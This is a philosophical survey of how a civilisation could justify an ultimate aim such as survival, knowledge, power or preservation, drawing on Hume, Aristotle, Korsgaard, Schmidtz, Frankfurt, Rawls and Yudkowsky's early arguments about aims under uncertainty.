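# Choosing an ultimate aim for a civilisation when none is given

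## What it means to ask for a civilisation's ultimate aim

A civilisation's ultimate aim is whatever its people and institutions pursue together as an end in itself. Religions, dynasties and revolutions have often claimed to supply one. Philosophers and researchers who study humanity's long-term future ask what a civilisation should aim at when nobody has given it a goal, and whether anyone could justify the answer. Four candidates recur in their work: long-run survival, knowledge, power, and the preservation of valuable things that already exist.

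People use the word "civilisation" in several ways, some of them self-flattering. Sandberg's *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025) defines it more neutrally, as a cohesive social structure that coordinates its parts across long stretches of time and space and changes its environment in an organised way for reasons that persist. Imperial China and Byzantium qualify. Humanity as a whole might too, though Sandberg grants that it is debatable whether the world currently coordinates well enough. Because this definition depends mainly on coordination, a human civilisation would end if people scattered into bands with no contact and no shared memory, even if the species survived.

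### Final and instrumental aims

A final aim is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental aim is something it pursues because it helps to achieve something else. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the standard illustration in the eighteenth century. Ask a man why he exercises, wrote Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, and he will answer that he wants to keep his health. Why does he want health? Because sickness is painful. Why does he hate pain? At this point, Hume thought, the man has no further reason to give. Exercise and health are instrumental aims for him, and the avoidance of pain is a final one. (Whether every such chain has to stop somewhere, and what anyone can say for the stopping point, is a problem of its own.)

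Philosophers make the same distinction when they speak of "final ends", as do writers on AI when they speak of "terminal goals". *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts fun and delicious food, which people want for their own sake, with plastic, which people manufacture without any deep love of making it.

This distinction is easy to get wrong when the agent is a whole civilisation. The same thing can be both a means and an end. Knowledge can cure diseases, for example, but some people would want to know how the universe began even if the answer never cured anything. Pursuing something for its own sake also does not make it worth pursuing, as with a miser whose final aim is money.

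A subtler mistake is to confuse what is good for someone with what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a healthy villain, whose health is good for him even though one can deny that it is good that he has it. Similarly, a slave-holding empire's survival might be good for the empire but bad overall. So even if a civilisation has an interest in lasting, it doesn't follow that it ought to last.

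### Survival, preservation, power and knowledge

The same encyclopedia article reproduces one of the longest lists of intrinsic goods in the literature, by the American philosopher William Frankena. It includes life, knowledge, power and security, as well as beauty, friendship and freedom. The article notes that the list leaves out wildernesses and animal species, which some people hold to be valuable in themselves. Such a list shows what thoughtful people have wanted for its own sake, but it doesn't help us choose when two entries conflict. The four candidates for a civilisation's aim do conflict when each is defined precisely enough.

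Survival means that the civilisation, or a successor it would accept as its own, continues to exist. The definition includes successors because civilisations change so much. Sandberg's example is the Meiji Restoration, the nineteenth-century upheaval that transformed Japanese society but arguably continued the same civilisation.

Preservation means keeping particular valuable things that exist now, even where a replacement would be as good or better. A flawless copy of a cathedral does not preserve the cathedral. A civilisation can therefore survive without preserving anything it valued. If every generation accepted the next as its heir, the civilisation could, over a long enough time, replace its languages, its art, its forests and finally the kind of creature that lives in it.

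Power is the general capacity to bring about outcomes, and it includes resources, technology and the ability to coordinate. For most of history, having more power probably helped humanity survive. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020) that this changed with nuclear weapons, when humanity's growing power over the world reached the point where humanity could destroy itself. Power also conflicts with preservation in more ordinary ways, such as when a dam built to generate electricity floods an old valley town.

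Knowledge is true understanding of the world, whether or not anyone can use it. Research into what makes a pathogen more lethal yields knowledge but may endanger survival. Archaeologists often take a burial mound apart to find out what it contains, giving up preservation for knowledge. A civilisation that moved its astronomers into energy and weapons work would gain power but learn less about distant galaxies.

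### Three ways to have no given aim

"Nobody has given this civilisation an aim" can describe different situations. There may be an aim that people do not know. People may hold several aims that they know well but cannot all satisfy. Or there may be no aim at all. Individuals can be in similar situations. *Terminal Value*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, says that humans cannot fully identify their final values through introspection and that those values are often contradictory. It adds that nobody knows whether humans have final values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

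The predicaments call for different advice. A ship's crew waiting for sealed orders does not know where it is going, but it can sensibly take on fuel, repair the hull and collect charts, since nearly any orders will require these things. In an early essay, *Predictions from Philosophy?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons similarly about science. He leaves open what the ultimate goals of a society or a species are, and guesses that much of the understanding people need does not depend on the answer.

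Now suppose that no orders will ever come and that the crew do not care where the ship goes. Why should they take on fuel? Hume argued that usefulness is only a tendency towards some end, and that if we were wholly indifferent to the end, we would be equally indifferent to the means. Advice to gather resources and keep options open depends on an aim that somebody will eventually have. Without such an aim, the crew have no reason to follow the advice, except perhaps if they merely lack an aim so far and could still discover something worth sailing for.

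When a civilisation's aims conflict, extra resources help only somewhat. They settle some disputes by making both projects possible, but they do not let anyone flood a valley and keep it dry. Two factions that agree on every fact about the valley can still disagree about what to do with it.

### Whether a civilisation can have an aim

In a mailing-list exchange of May 1999, Billy Brown objected bluntly to the whole enterprise: "Civilizations don't have goals, purposes, desires or ends"; only individuals do. In *Goals*, jonwill (1999) answered that humanity's lack of a guiding philosophy may have contributed to hunger, preventable disease and environmental damage, and that without a goal happenstance decides where a traveller ends up. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Brown's objection, because it assumes that a civilisation can have goals as a traveller does.

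A better answer comes from philosophical work on group agency, above all Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). Pettit's later summary, *Five elements of group agency* (2023), starts with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water. They act together, but nothing about how the group works determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff. A company, a church or a club, by contrast, has procedures for working out how to pursue its purposes, and in what order, when circumstances change, and those procedures continue when the staff change. Pettit counts states as group agents too.

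List and Pettit's best-known result makes it hard to claim that a company's goals are just its members' goals added up. *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of their book, puts the aggregation of judgements at the centre of their account. The central puzzle about aggregation is what they call the "discursive dilemma". Suppose three councils must decide on a vast construction project that would destroy some old cities. Each council will approve the project only if it thinks both that the project makes survival more secure and that the gain is worth the loss.

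| | Does it make survival more secure? | Is the gain worth the loss? | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council B | Yes | No | No |
| Council C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each council is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The civilisation therefore needs a rule for reaching a decision. It builds if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. The councils' opinions are the same in both cases, so the group's judgement depends on the voting procedure as well as on their opinions. On this basis, List and Pettit treat some groups as agents in their own right.

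In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that talk of group agents is a fiction. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) doubt that List and Pettit's axioms naturally describe real groups. They think an apparent group agent may reduce to its members once one looks closely at how those members deliberate. This dispute has limited bearing on drafting an aim, because a constitution guides officials even if the state's agency is only a useful fiction.

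The harder problem is that humanity as a whole may be closer to the people on the beach than to the company. Ord accepts that humanity is not a coherent agent, but replies that companies and countries also have internal disagreements, and people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. The comparison is somewhat weak, since companies and countries have the procedures Pettit describes and humanity mostly lacks them. Sandberg is more guarded. He calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy questionable, because no institution has enough control over what states do, but he points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as signs that a more capable collective agent could develop.

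A civilisation may never organise itself into an agent. Schwenkenbecher argues in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* that individuals in an unstructured group can still act jointly and hold duties jointly, even though the group is not an agent. *Abilities and Obligations* (2023) takes the stricter view that a large unorganised group such as "humanity" can have abilities but not obligations, because an obligation has to guide action. An aim also has to guide action, so if the stricter view is right, a proposed aim for humanity is incomplete until it names the bodies that would act on it.

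### What an aim would do, and what would justify it

A civilisation can manage most daily business without a final aim, because harvests, hospitals and public order serve nearly any purpose it might have. A final aim becomes useful when purposes conflict and somebody must decide how much of one to give up for another. Sandberg mentions the old "coal question", whether to leave fossil fuels in the ground for future generations even if that makes people alive now somewhat worse off. A draft that only lists survival, knowledge, power and preservation as good cannot settle such a question unless it also ranks them or specifies how much of one is worth giving up for another.

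A civilisation most needs to know its ultimate aim before it makes an irreversible choice, because it cannot rely on trial and error to correct a mistake. Engineers can reroute a badly placed road and learn from the error. But nobody can recover an unrecorded language after its last speaker dies, and an extinct civilisation cannot learn from its extinction.

A proposed aim is not justified just because the civilisation's institutions already pursue it. Pettit points out that the members of a group agent must take part intentionally but need not do so willingly, like workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. So citizens can keep a civilisation on a course that few of them would defend. The aim has to be justified to people, or at least to minds, and how hard that is depends on which people or minds they are.

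The most ambitious justification of an ultimate aim would persuade any possible mind that could follow the argument. It could not appeal to love of children or hatred of pain, since some minds might have neither. If Hume is right, no such argument exists, because reason only shows what leads to what, and a preference between outcomes has to come from sentiment.

It is far easier to persuade people who already care about something. If a man wants his grandchildren to flourish, we can show him that this gives him a reason to want their civilisation to last. Unfortunately, appealing to what people already care about also works when their concerns are bad, so a people brought up to admire conquest will find the case for power very convincing.

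An aim should therefore also be one that the people it addresses would still endorse after learning the relevant facts, hearing the rival proposals and finding the contradictions in their own views. Even Hume allows for this, since he insists that we clear up every doubtful fact before we approve or condemn. Philosophers disagree about why such endorsement should count. An answer on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers reply to readers' questions, starts from the principle that a thing is intrinsically valuable if and only if a rational, informed person would judge it worth pursuing for its own sake. Objectivists and subjectivists can both accept this, but objectivists say that the person judges it so because it is valuable, while subjectivists say that it is valuable because the person judges it so. A drafter can ignore this dispute as long as informed people agree on the aim. If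 they disagree, an objectivist will conclude that somebody is mistaken, while a subjectivist may conclude that the aim is justified for only some of them.

Anyone who drafts an aim, or judges someone else's draft, faces the remaining problems in roughly this order. The first is how to justify an aim that serves no further aim, and what to do if there is no such aim or nothing matters. The next is to remove whatever is only a means, as power probably is, and to test whether survival, preservation and knowledge are ends in themselves. Several aims may pass this test without any certainty about which is right, so the drafter needs a way to weigh them and, in particular, to decide how much a civilisation should give up for survival. The last problem is whether to postpone the decision or adopt an aim without proof, on terms that let later generations correct it.

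## How to justify an aim that serves no further aim

Suppose a drafter proposes that her civilisation should increase knowledge, and somebody asks why. She answers that knowledge helps doctors to cure diseases, and that curing diseases lets people live longer and suffer less. If she is then asked why that matters, and so on for each answer, she can keep giving new reasons forever, return to one she has already given, or stop at an aim for which she has no further reason. None of these seems to justify her proposal. If the reasons never end, each depends on a further one she has yet to give. If they go round in a circle, any aim can be supported in the same way. And if she may stop wherever she likes, a rival drafter may choose conquest as the ultimate aim on the same grounds.

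Philosophers have proposed several ways out of this regress, and her proposal is a good test of them. Two faults are common in their arguments. Some arguments include the aim in a premise, so they convince only people who already held it. Others work equally well if one replaces "increase knowledge" with "conquer the neighbours". Such an argument may give a civilisation a reason to have some final aim, but no reason to choose this one.

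### Aristotle, Hume and the end of the chain

Aristotle argues in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* that people do not choose everything for the sake of something else. They make bridles for riding, and generals use cavalry for victory. But if every aim served a further aim, the series would never end and desire would be "empty and vain". An end that people want for its own sake, and for whose sake they want everything else, would be the chief good.

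The argument shows at most that every chain of aims ends, not that they all end in the same aim. Every road may lead to a town without all roads leading to the same town. Aristotle states his claim as a conditional, and he later allows for several final ends and looks for the "most final" among them. In his ranking, people want wealth and flutes only for what they can do with them. They want honour, pleasure and reason for their own sake, but also because they expect them to bring happiness, which nobody wants for the sake of anything else. Knowledge would then be a final end, though not the most final one, and Aristotle accordingly lets politics decide which sciences a state studies and how far each class of citizens should take them.

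Aristotle admits that calling the highest aim "happiness" settles little, because people agree on the word but not on what it means. Some mean pleasure and others honour, and the same man may say health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. To define it, Aristotle asks what humans characteristically do, as one might ask about a flute-player or a carpenter. He rules out growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses share, and settles on rational activity, done well over a complete life. This comes close to making knowledge part of the highest aim. But humans are also the only animals that cook their food or stockpile bombs, and it doesn't follow that they should do more of either. Someone still has to judge which distinctive activity is worth doing well, and a drafter who picks inquiry has already given it a special place.

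Aristotle thinks that not everything can be argued for. He writes that we should not demand a cause in all matters alike, since we grasp some first principles by perception and others by habituation. Students of politics therefore need a good upbringing before they begin. People who grew up among books and honest teachers may need no justification for learning beyond that upbringing. But a general's son who grew up on stories of conquest also has starting points, and anyone who calls his upbringing bad must already know which aims are good.

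The chain that Hume traced from exercise to the avoidance of pain also stops, but he denied that reason chooses where. He argued that reason can discover only facts and relations, and that neither amounts to a value. The wrong in ingratitude, for example, cannot be the contrast between the good one person does and the ill he receives in return, because someone who returns good for ill creates the same contrast, and people often praise him for it. A young tree that grows above its parent and destroys it stands in the same relation to it as Nero did to his mother Agrippina, whom he murdered, but nobody blames the tree. Hume concluded that even when we know every fact and relation, we still need a feeling about them to judge something good or bad.

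Suppose one civilisation understands how the universe began and another does not. A complete description of the two would list telescopes, theories and hours of work. On Hume's view, an official who reads both descriptions and doesn't care about the difference has not missed a fact. This does not make the choice of aims a matter of whim. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) argues that Hume was no moral sceptic and gave reason a major role in determining moral principles, and Hume traced moral approval to a feeling for the happiness of mankind. So a drafter who proposes this knowledge as an aim can justify it to people who care about the sick, although they would then value it only as a means to helping the sick. She can also justify it to curious people, but only by appealing to the desire for knowledge that she hoped to support.

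### Claims that need no proof

The English philosophers Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, writing on either side of 1900, hoped to end the chain of justification at a truth instead of a feeling. They held that some claims about what is good in itself have no proof and need none, because a person who understands such a claim and thinks it over carefully can see that it is true. Moore tested whether a thing was good in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether it would still be good. (Aristotle had used a similar check when he named intelligence and sight as things that people pursue even when isolated from other things.) The drafter could then argue that whatever careful reflection reveals as good in itself is worth pursuing for its own sake, that careful reflection reveals knowledge to be good in itself, and that a civilisation therefore has a reason to pursue knowledge.

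Sidgwick knew that habit is easily mistaken for insight, so he required a self-evident claim to be clear, to survive careful reflection, to be consistent with other self-evident claims, and not to be denied by other competent judges. The claim that knowledge is good in itself does badly on the last test. Sidgwick thought that only desirable states of consciousness were ultimately good, and Moore gave knowledge little or no value by itself. W. D. Ross, who translated Aristotle's *Ethics* and relied on the same kind of reflection, put knowledge on his short list of intrinsic goods. An intuitionist can reply that mathematicians also disagree, and nobody concludes that mathematics has no truths. But mathematicians can usually ask each other for a proof, whereas people who disagree about what is self-evident have no further evidence to offer. They may also be mistaking their own training for a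 discovery. Piper remarks in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that values can be so deeply ingrained that people view them as part of the world.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that even if there were facts about what people have reason to do, and everyone agreed on them, a person could still ask, "Why should I care about these facts?" Tanyi (2017) sets out her argument in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*. Her main example is the principle that one has reason to take the means to one's ends. If this principle is just one more fact, a person can ask why she should apply it. A defender could reply that everyone already has the end of taking the means to their ends, and that applying the principle is a means to that end. But this gives a person a reason only if she has reason to take the means to her ends, which is the principle the defender set out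 to establish.

Tanyi extends the challenge to philosophers who ground reasons in desires. It is also only a fact about people that more knowledge would satisfy their curiosity, and they can ask why that fact should guide them. An intuitionist may find this question strange, because if knowledge really is worth pursuing, it is unclear what someone who asks whether to care still wants to know. The intuitionist has a point, since there may be no better answer than to repeat that knowledge is worth pursuing, but repeating it won't persuade anyone who doubted it.

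Another response to the challenge is to deny that the questioning has to start. The philosopher Peter Railton points out that people rely on their senses and memory without first judging them to be reliable. He thinks they can also trust by default that what they want is worth wanting. An astronomer would then need no argument before acting on her curiosity. Tanyi objects, borrowing an idea from T. M. Scanlon, that such trust depends on standing judgements about what counts as a good ground for acting. These judgements are inactive until something goes wrong, but they need justifying too. By the time anybody drafts a final aim for a civilisation, something usually has gone wrong, so default trust tends to be unavailable when the drafter needs it. For example, two purposes may conflict because some people want to spend the telescope money on a hospital.

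### The value of whoever does the choosing

Korsgaard's own way of stopping the regress starts from the fact that people choose things at all. Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, reconstructs it in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Rational agents necessarily regard their ends as objectively good.
2. Nothing is objectively good independently of rational beings.
3. If both of these are true, rational agents necessarily regard their own capacity for rational choice as unconditionally good.
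4. If they regard that capacity as unconditionally good, they should always treat humanity as an end in itself.
5. Therefore, rational agents should always treat humanity as an end in itself.

"Humanity" here means the capacity for rational choice, wherever it occurs. Something counts as objectively good if it is good unconditionally, or if it is good under certain conditions and those conditions are met.

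Kahn illustrates the regress with a piece of chocolate. If I decide to eat it, I take eating it to be good, but only if I want it. Wanting something is not enough to make it good, since someone with gout may want red meat that will harm him. So eating the chocolate must also contribute to my happiness. My happiness is good only if I deserve it, and I deserve it only if I have a good will. Korsgaard thinks the regress ends here, because a good will is just the capacity for rational choice working as it should.

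The argument reaches the same conclusion if a telescope replaces the chocolate. It supports the astronomers, and everyone else who can set ends, but not astronomy in particular. Two civilisations could fully accept it and devote themselves to different aims, one to physics and the other to choral music. It does limit the aims the drafter can adopt. A research programme that experimented on unwilling prisoners would treat their capacity to set ends as a mere tool, when on this view that capacity is what makes research worth anything. Subjugating the neighbours would do the same, so this argument, unlike many others, does not support conquest equally well.

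But the argument's premises are open to doubt. People sometimes say that they know their ends are bad and do not care, and Korsgaard has to reply that they are confused or lying. She defends the second premise by arguing that we cannot detect a goodness that exists apart from us. An intuitionist will say that careful reflection can detect it, and Kahn notes that the argument fails without the second premise. The step from a good will to the mere capacity for choice is also suspect, because a thing need not have the same value as a perfect specimen of it. It is unclear whether real, imperfect reasoners must regard their capacity for choice as the source of value. Kahn imagines a twelfth-century theist, versed in the theology of her time, for whom it may be more rational to think her ends good in themselves.

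Korsgaard later extended the argument to animals. She argues that when people value themselves, they value in part their interest in not suffering, which they have as sentient creatures. Consistency then requires them to respect that interest in chickens and sows as well. Critics replied that we might value our animal nature only because it is the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard thinks nobody can sincerely believe this. If you were about to lose your reason and could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, she thinks you would still care about the choice.

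Some people apparently would. When Kahn gives his students a related case, in which a torturer first wipes their memories, only a handful say that they should be afraid. A classroom is weak evidence, and, as Kahn admits, losing one's memories is not the same as losing one's reason. His better objection is that the original regress argument made rational choice the condition of all other value. If it is, animal interests have value only through the rational beings who have them, which Korsgaard's extension of the argument to animals denies. She could give up the special place of rational choice and start instead from creatures for whom things can go well or badly, but she would then need a new argument for ending the regress there. This matters for a civilisation devoted to knowledge because it has to decide what its laboratories may do to mice.

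### Aims that come with being an agent

Constitutivists look for standards that even a sceptic cannot refuse, because those standards come with being an agent. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) divides their programme into the claim that the norms of rationality and morality follow from what makes something an agent, and the claim that we cannot help being agents. Someone who keeps moving his knights diagonally is not playing chess, but he doesn't have to play chess. If agency has rules of the same kind and nobody can stop being an agent, those rules bind everyone.

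Constitutivists disagree about what the rules are. Korsgaard thinks that to act is to make oneself into a unified person. J. David Velleman thinks that agents aim to make sense of what they do, which should interest anyone who favours knowledge as the ultimate aim.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues against every version at once. He imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to come with agency. If told that it cannot count as an agent without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent can answer that it is happy not to count as one. Enoch argues that the standards of agency bind only those who have a reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess. The reason to be an agent would have to come from something other than agency.

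Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, covers all our other activities. People are acting whether they play chess, give it up or wonder whether to learn it. Nobody can suspend her agency while she decides whether to be an agent, because only agents weigh reasons. Even a person considering suicide asks whether she has a good enough reason, and so accepts the standards of agency while she decides. A shmagent that argues with the constitutivist is therefore an agent after all, and although one that does not argue may well exist, it raises no objection.

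This seems right as far as it goes, although Ferrero grants that an agent who examined agency by its own standards might fail to vindicate it. Other constitutivists think Enoch's question needs no answer. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also finds the objection overrated, but argues that philosophers on both sides are wrong about where the norm's authority comes from.

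Answering the shmagent objection would still not give the drafter her aim. Ferrero deliberately leaves open whether any substantive norm follows from the nature of agency, and some critics think that agency involves too little for one to follow. An agent needs some true beliefs about its surroundings and, if Velleman is right, some understanding of its own conduct. This is a reason to keep accurate maps and honest records, but hardly a reason to study distant galaxies. To derive the aim "increase knowledge", the drafter would have to include curiosity in the definition of an agent, and a militarist could include the will to dominate in the same way.

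A civilisation can also lose its agency more easily than a person can. Pettit argues that a group needs settled procedures for pursuing its purposes to be an agent. If he is right, a civilisation can stop being an agent without deciding to, when its institutions collapse. Its members will still be agents, bound by any norms that come with agency.

### Wanting something to live for

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) accepts that nobody pursues a final end for the sake of something further, but he thinks people can have further reasons for acquiring one. He distinguishes four kinds of end, and a single end can be of more than one kind.

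| Kind of end | What makes it that kind | Schmidtz's example | An example for a civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | It helps to bring about something else | Running two miles to become healthy | Studying a virus to cure a disease |
| Constitutive | Pursuing it is one way of pursuing something more general | Running two miles as one's aerobic exercise | Mapping the stars as one way to increase knowledge |
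| Final | One pursues it for its own sake | Running two miles just to be out running | Mapping the stars because people want to know what is there |
| Maieutic | One achieves it by coming to have other ends | Settling on a career | Settling on something for the civilisation to devote itself to |

"Maieutic" refers to midwifery, a common image for how Socrates helped students give birth to ideas. Schmidtz's main example is Kate, a teenager who wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She settles on surgery, trains for it and comes to care about it for its own sake. Choosing surgery was a means of settling on a career, but practising it is not, because she has already settled on one. If she had gone into medicine only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped wanting prestige. Her wish to find a career also disappears once she satisfies it, but she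 still cares about surgery.

Schmidtz argues that Kate may have chosen surgery to have something to live for without that being why she still does it. He compares this with her marriage. Kate also wanted to find a husband, and she found one. If she were devoted to him only as a means of having someone to live for, then after his death she would simply start looking for a replacement. She cannot, because she has become devoted to that particular man. Whether people's reasons for starting something differ from their reasons for continuing is a psychological question, and experience suggests that they often do. For example, many people join a choir to make friends and keep singing after those friends have left.

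Schmidtz explains the wish for something to live for by the desire to survive, which people mostly have without having chosen it. Having something to live for strengthens their will to survive and so improves their chances. People therefore acquire other final ends, which in turn give them a reason to survive, because surviving allows them to pursue those ends. Schmidtz does not treat survival as simply a biological given, because the will to survive varies in strength and decays in people who find nothing that survival is for. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind. A desire for happiness or a dread of boredom could also serve as the starting point, but his argument does not work for someone who has no desire to live and no other desire that could play the same part.

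Schmidtz admits that this reasoning is circular. He considers the circle harmless because its links are empirical claims that could be false. People without a purpose might, for instance, survive just as well. He adds that once every choice in the chain has a reason, no further choice is left to justify. This answers the complaint that the circle is empty, but it does not distinguish good ends from bad ones, since the members of a violent cult may also live longer for having a cause. Schmidtz therefore aims to show only that final ends can be rational as choices, and he leaves open whether anything can be said about the rationality of ends in themselves.

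He does offer some rules of thumb for comparing ends. A good end is demanding without being overwhelming, suits the talents of the person pursuing it, leaves that person able to care about other things, and preferably gives others a reason to depend on that person. Permanent intoxication fails several of these tests. "Increase knowledge" does well, because research is hard, uses many talents and shows no sign of running out.

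However, these rules mostly favour the activity of seeking knowledge over the knowledge it produces. Schmidtz observes that people who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. By that standard, a civilisation should prefer spending decades working out a theorem to finding it in a book, whereas someone who wanted knowledge for its own sake would open the book. The rules also don't exclude conquest, which is demanding, calls on many talents and makes soldiers depend on one another.

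Schmidtz writes about individuals, but much of his account fits a civilisation that has become rich and safe. He says that people who struggle to feed their children have no need to ask what they are living for, and that the need arises when survival becomes too easy to keep them busy. He also observes that people grow into the choices they make for themselves and feel much less pull towards choices that others make for them, which counts against a permanent aim. The generation that adopts "increase knowledge" may come to love it, but its grandchildren will have the justification Schmidtz describes only if they take up the aim themselves.

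### Finding that one already cares

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that nobody could choose ends from nothing. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, he argues that a person cannot ask how he should live unless he already cares about some things, because he would have nothing to judge the answers by. Most parents, for example, love their children without having decided to. Schmidtz adds that people need no reason to adopt unchosen ends, since they already have them, but they do need a reason to reject them.

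On this view, the drafter works more like an anthropologist. She finds out what her people already care about and states it clearly. If they keep archives, argue about comets and teach their children to read before teaching them to plough, "increase knowledge" may describe their aim well. She does not have to prove that knowledge is good. But people also care about feuds and racial purity, and a faithful description would have to include these.

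Frankfurt had an answer to part of this problem. People have desires about their desires, like the smoker who wishes he did not want to smoke, and these second-order desires can serve as a standard for judging the desires that move us to act. But if a second-order desire needs the approval of a third-order desire to have authority, and the third needs a fourth, the regress returns. Frankfurt held that a person can end the series without being arbitrary, by identifying so decisively with one of his desires that no further question remains.

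Piper objects that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains. An observant person will keep noticing an unresolved matter, and a desire does not gain authority because someone lacked the stamina to question it further. The objection is even stronger against a civilisation, because a government can declare the debate about its final aim closed and punish those who reopen it, and outsiders may mistake the resulting silence for commitment.

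A defender of Frankfurt can answer that doubts also need grounds. If someone has looked hard at what he cares about and found nothing wrong with it, the mere possibility of another question is a poor reason to stop caring. Frankfurt also did not think that what people care about is fixed for good. Schmidtz compares such starting points to childhood, which everyone outgrows, and notes that repeated choices gradually change a person's character. If so, people could start from what they care about now, but they would still need some way of improving on it.

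### Using one's present judgement to examine itself

The usual method of improvement is reflective equilibrium, a term from the American philosopher John Rawls. One starts from judgements that seem secure and looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, one revises whichever seems weaker, and continues until they fit. In the wider version, one also considers rival theories and relevant facts. No judgement serves as a foundation, and all are open to change.

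This would force the drafter to change her aim. "Increase knowledge" implies that a civilisation should count the grains of sand on every beach, since that would add to what it knows. Hardly anyone believes that, so she might narrow the aim to knowledge that explains something important. The case of the unwilling prisoners would lead her to limit the methods a civilisation may use. If she then imagined a vast archive that nobody can read, she would see that somebody has to understand what the civilisation discovers. After a few rounds she might propose that people should come to understand important things without mistreating anyone. This is a better aim than her first, but it depends heavily on the word "important", and whoever judges what is important will draw on other aims.

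Critics have long complained that such a procedure only makes people's prejudices consistent. The best-known reply among writers on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, although it is mostly about beliefs rather than ends. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should trust Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. It has worked before, but relying on that assumes that the future will resemble the past. He imagines beings with the opposite habit, who expect whatever has usually happened to stop happening. They defend their rule by pointing out that it has never worked before, which by their own reasoning is grounds to expect it to work next time.

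Yudkowsky exempts no assumption from examination, and he examines them with his present mind because he has no other. If one of his principles does badly by his own standards, he changes it and looks again with the improved set. To distinguish this from ordinary circular reasoning, he gives the example of a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nobody can plausibly explain how the writing came to match the atom. There is such an explanation for the human brain, since natural selection would have eliminated creatures whose reasoning was hopelessly unsuited to the world.

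The advice to keep examining every aim with all the judgement one has carries over well to ends. So does his remark that people usually lose a faith from within, when they notice that it fails by its own standards. For example, a people devoted to military glory can notice that its wars have brought it mostly widows and debt.

The appeal to natural selection does not carry over from beliefs to aims. Yudkowsky concedes that most randomly generated minds would be wrong even after making their beliefs coherent, and he answers that evolution did not produce us at random. Evolution had some tendency to favour true beliefs about predators and cliffs, because false ones killed people. But it favoured desires that led to offspring, whether or not what people desired was worthwhile. We also have no test for aims that corresponds to weighing the helium atom. If Hume is right, no observation could show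 a civilisation that it was wrong to want knowledge, or conquest, for its own sake. A moral realist will answer that reflection can show this, which leads back to the disagreements between Sidgwick, Moore and Ross.

Coherence therefore gives the drafter better grounds for rejecting an aim than for adopting one. She can show people that an aim rests on a factual mistake, or that it conflicts with something they care about more. If an aim survives both tests, she can fairly say her people have no reason of their own to give it up. But a nation of conquerors who had checked their facts and removed their contradictions could say the same. To change their minds, she would have to find something else they already cared about.

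## Starting with no aim, and with the possibility that nothing matters

Reflective equilibrium needs judgements to start from, and Schmidtz's circle of reasons needs a desire to live, so neither helps a civilisation that cares about nothing. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a mind with no aims, and no idea whether anything matters, could still reason its way to an aim. He later rejected the argument, but philosophers still debate one of its steps, the claim that anyone making a decision can ignore the possibility that nothing matters.

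### From a blank slate to an aim

In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1997) hoped that somebody would one day engineer a goal that justified itself, and put the chance of success between 20% and 70%. He thought people should carry on living in the meantime, because they can still give up later if life turns out to be meaningless, but can't reverse giving up if it turns out to have a meaning.

Two years later he had become more ambitious. He opened his *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) by telling readers that humanity's role is to become or create its successors, and he expected people to be able to enhance their own minds within a couple of decades. By "the meaning of life" he meant something practical, a reason to get up in the morning, and not a purpose of the universe. He gave the core of his argument in mailing-list posts of that year and retold the whole of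 it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay of 2008. In outline:

1. Either some outcome has value, or every outcome has a value of zero.
2. If every outcome has a value of zero, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility cancels out when one compares choices.
3. A mind can therefore always act as if something matters, even if it doubts that anything does.
4. Nobody knows what matters, and people have argued about it for so long that the question is probably too hard for humans.
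5. A greater intelligence could find the answer, and would act on it.
6. Therefore, if anything is the right thing to do, building a greater intelligence is.

The third step concerns action rather than belief. In a semi-formal version for an artificial mind, Yudkowsky (1999) gave an unknown probability to the claim that some goal has nonzero value. This probability multiplies the value of every option equally, so the mind can divide it out and compare its options without knowing how likely it is that anything matters.

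A mind that starts with no aim needs some way to get from "something may matter" to a plan. Yudkowsky relied on rules of thumb that apply to any goal. For example, thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so a mind could see value in thinking about the goal before it knew what the goal was. He called the results "interim" goals, because they follow from what the mind knows, and contrasted them with "arbitrary" goals that programmers impose at the start.

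Yudkowsky argues that even a civilisation that doubts any ultimate aim exists should gather resources, since they will help if something is worth pursuing and nothing is lost if nothing is. He argues that it should also look for someone intelligent enough to work out what it ought to aim for.

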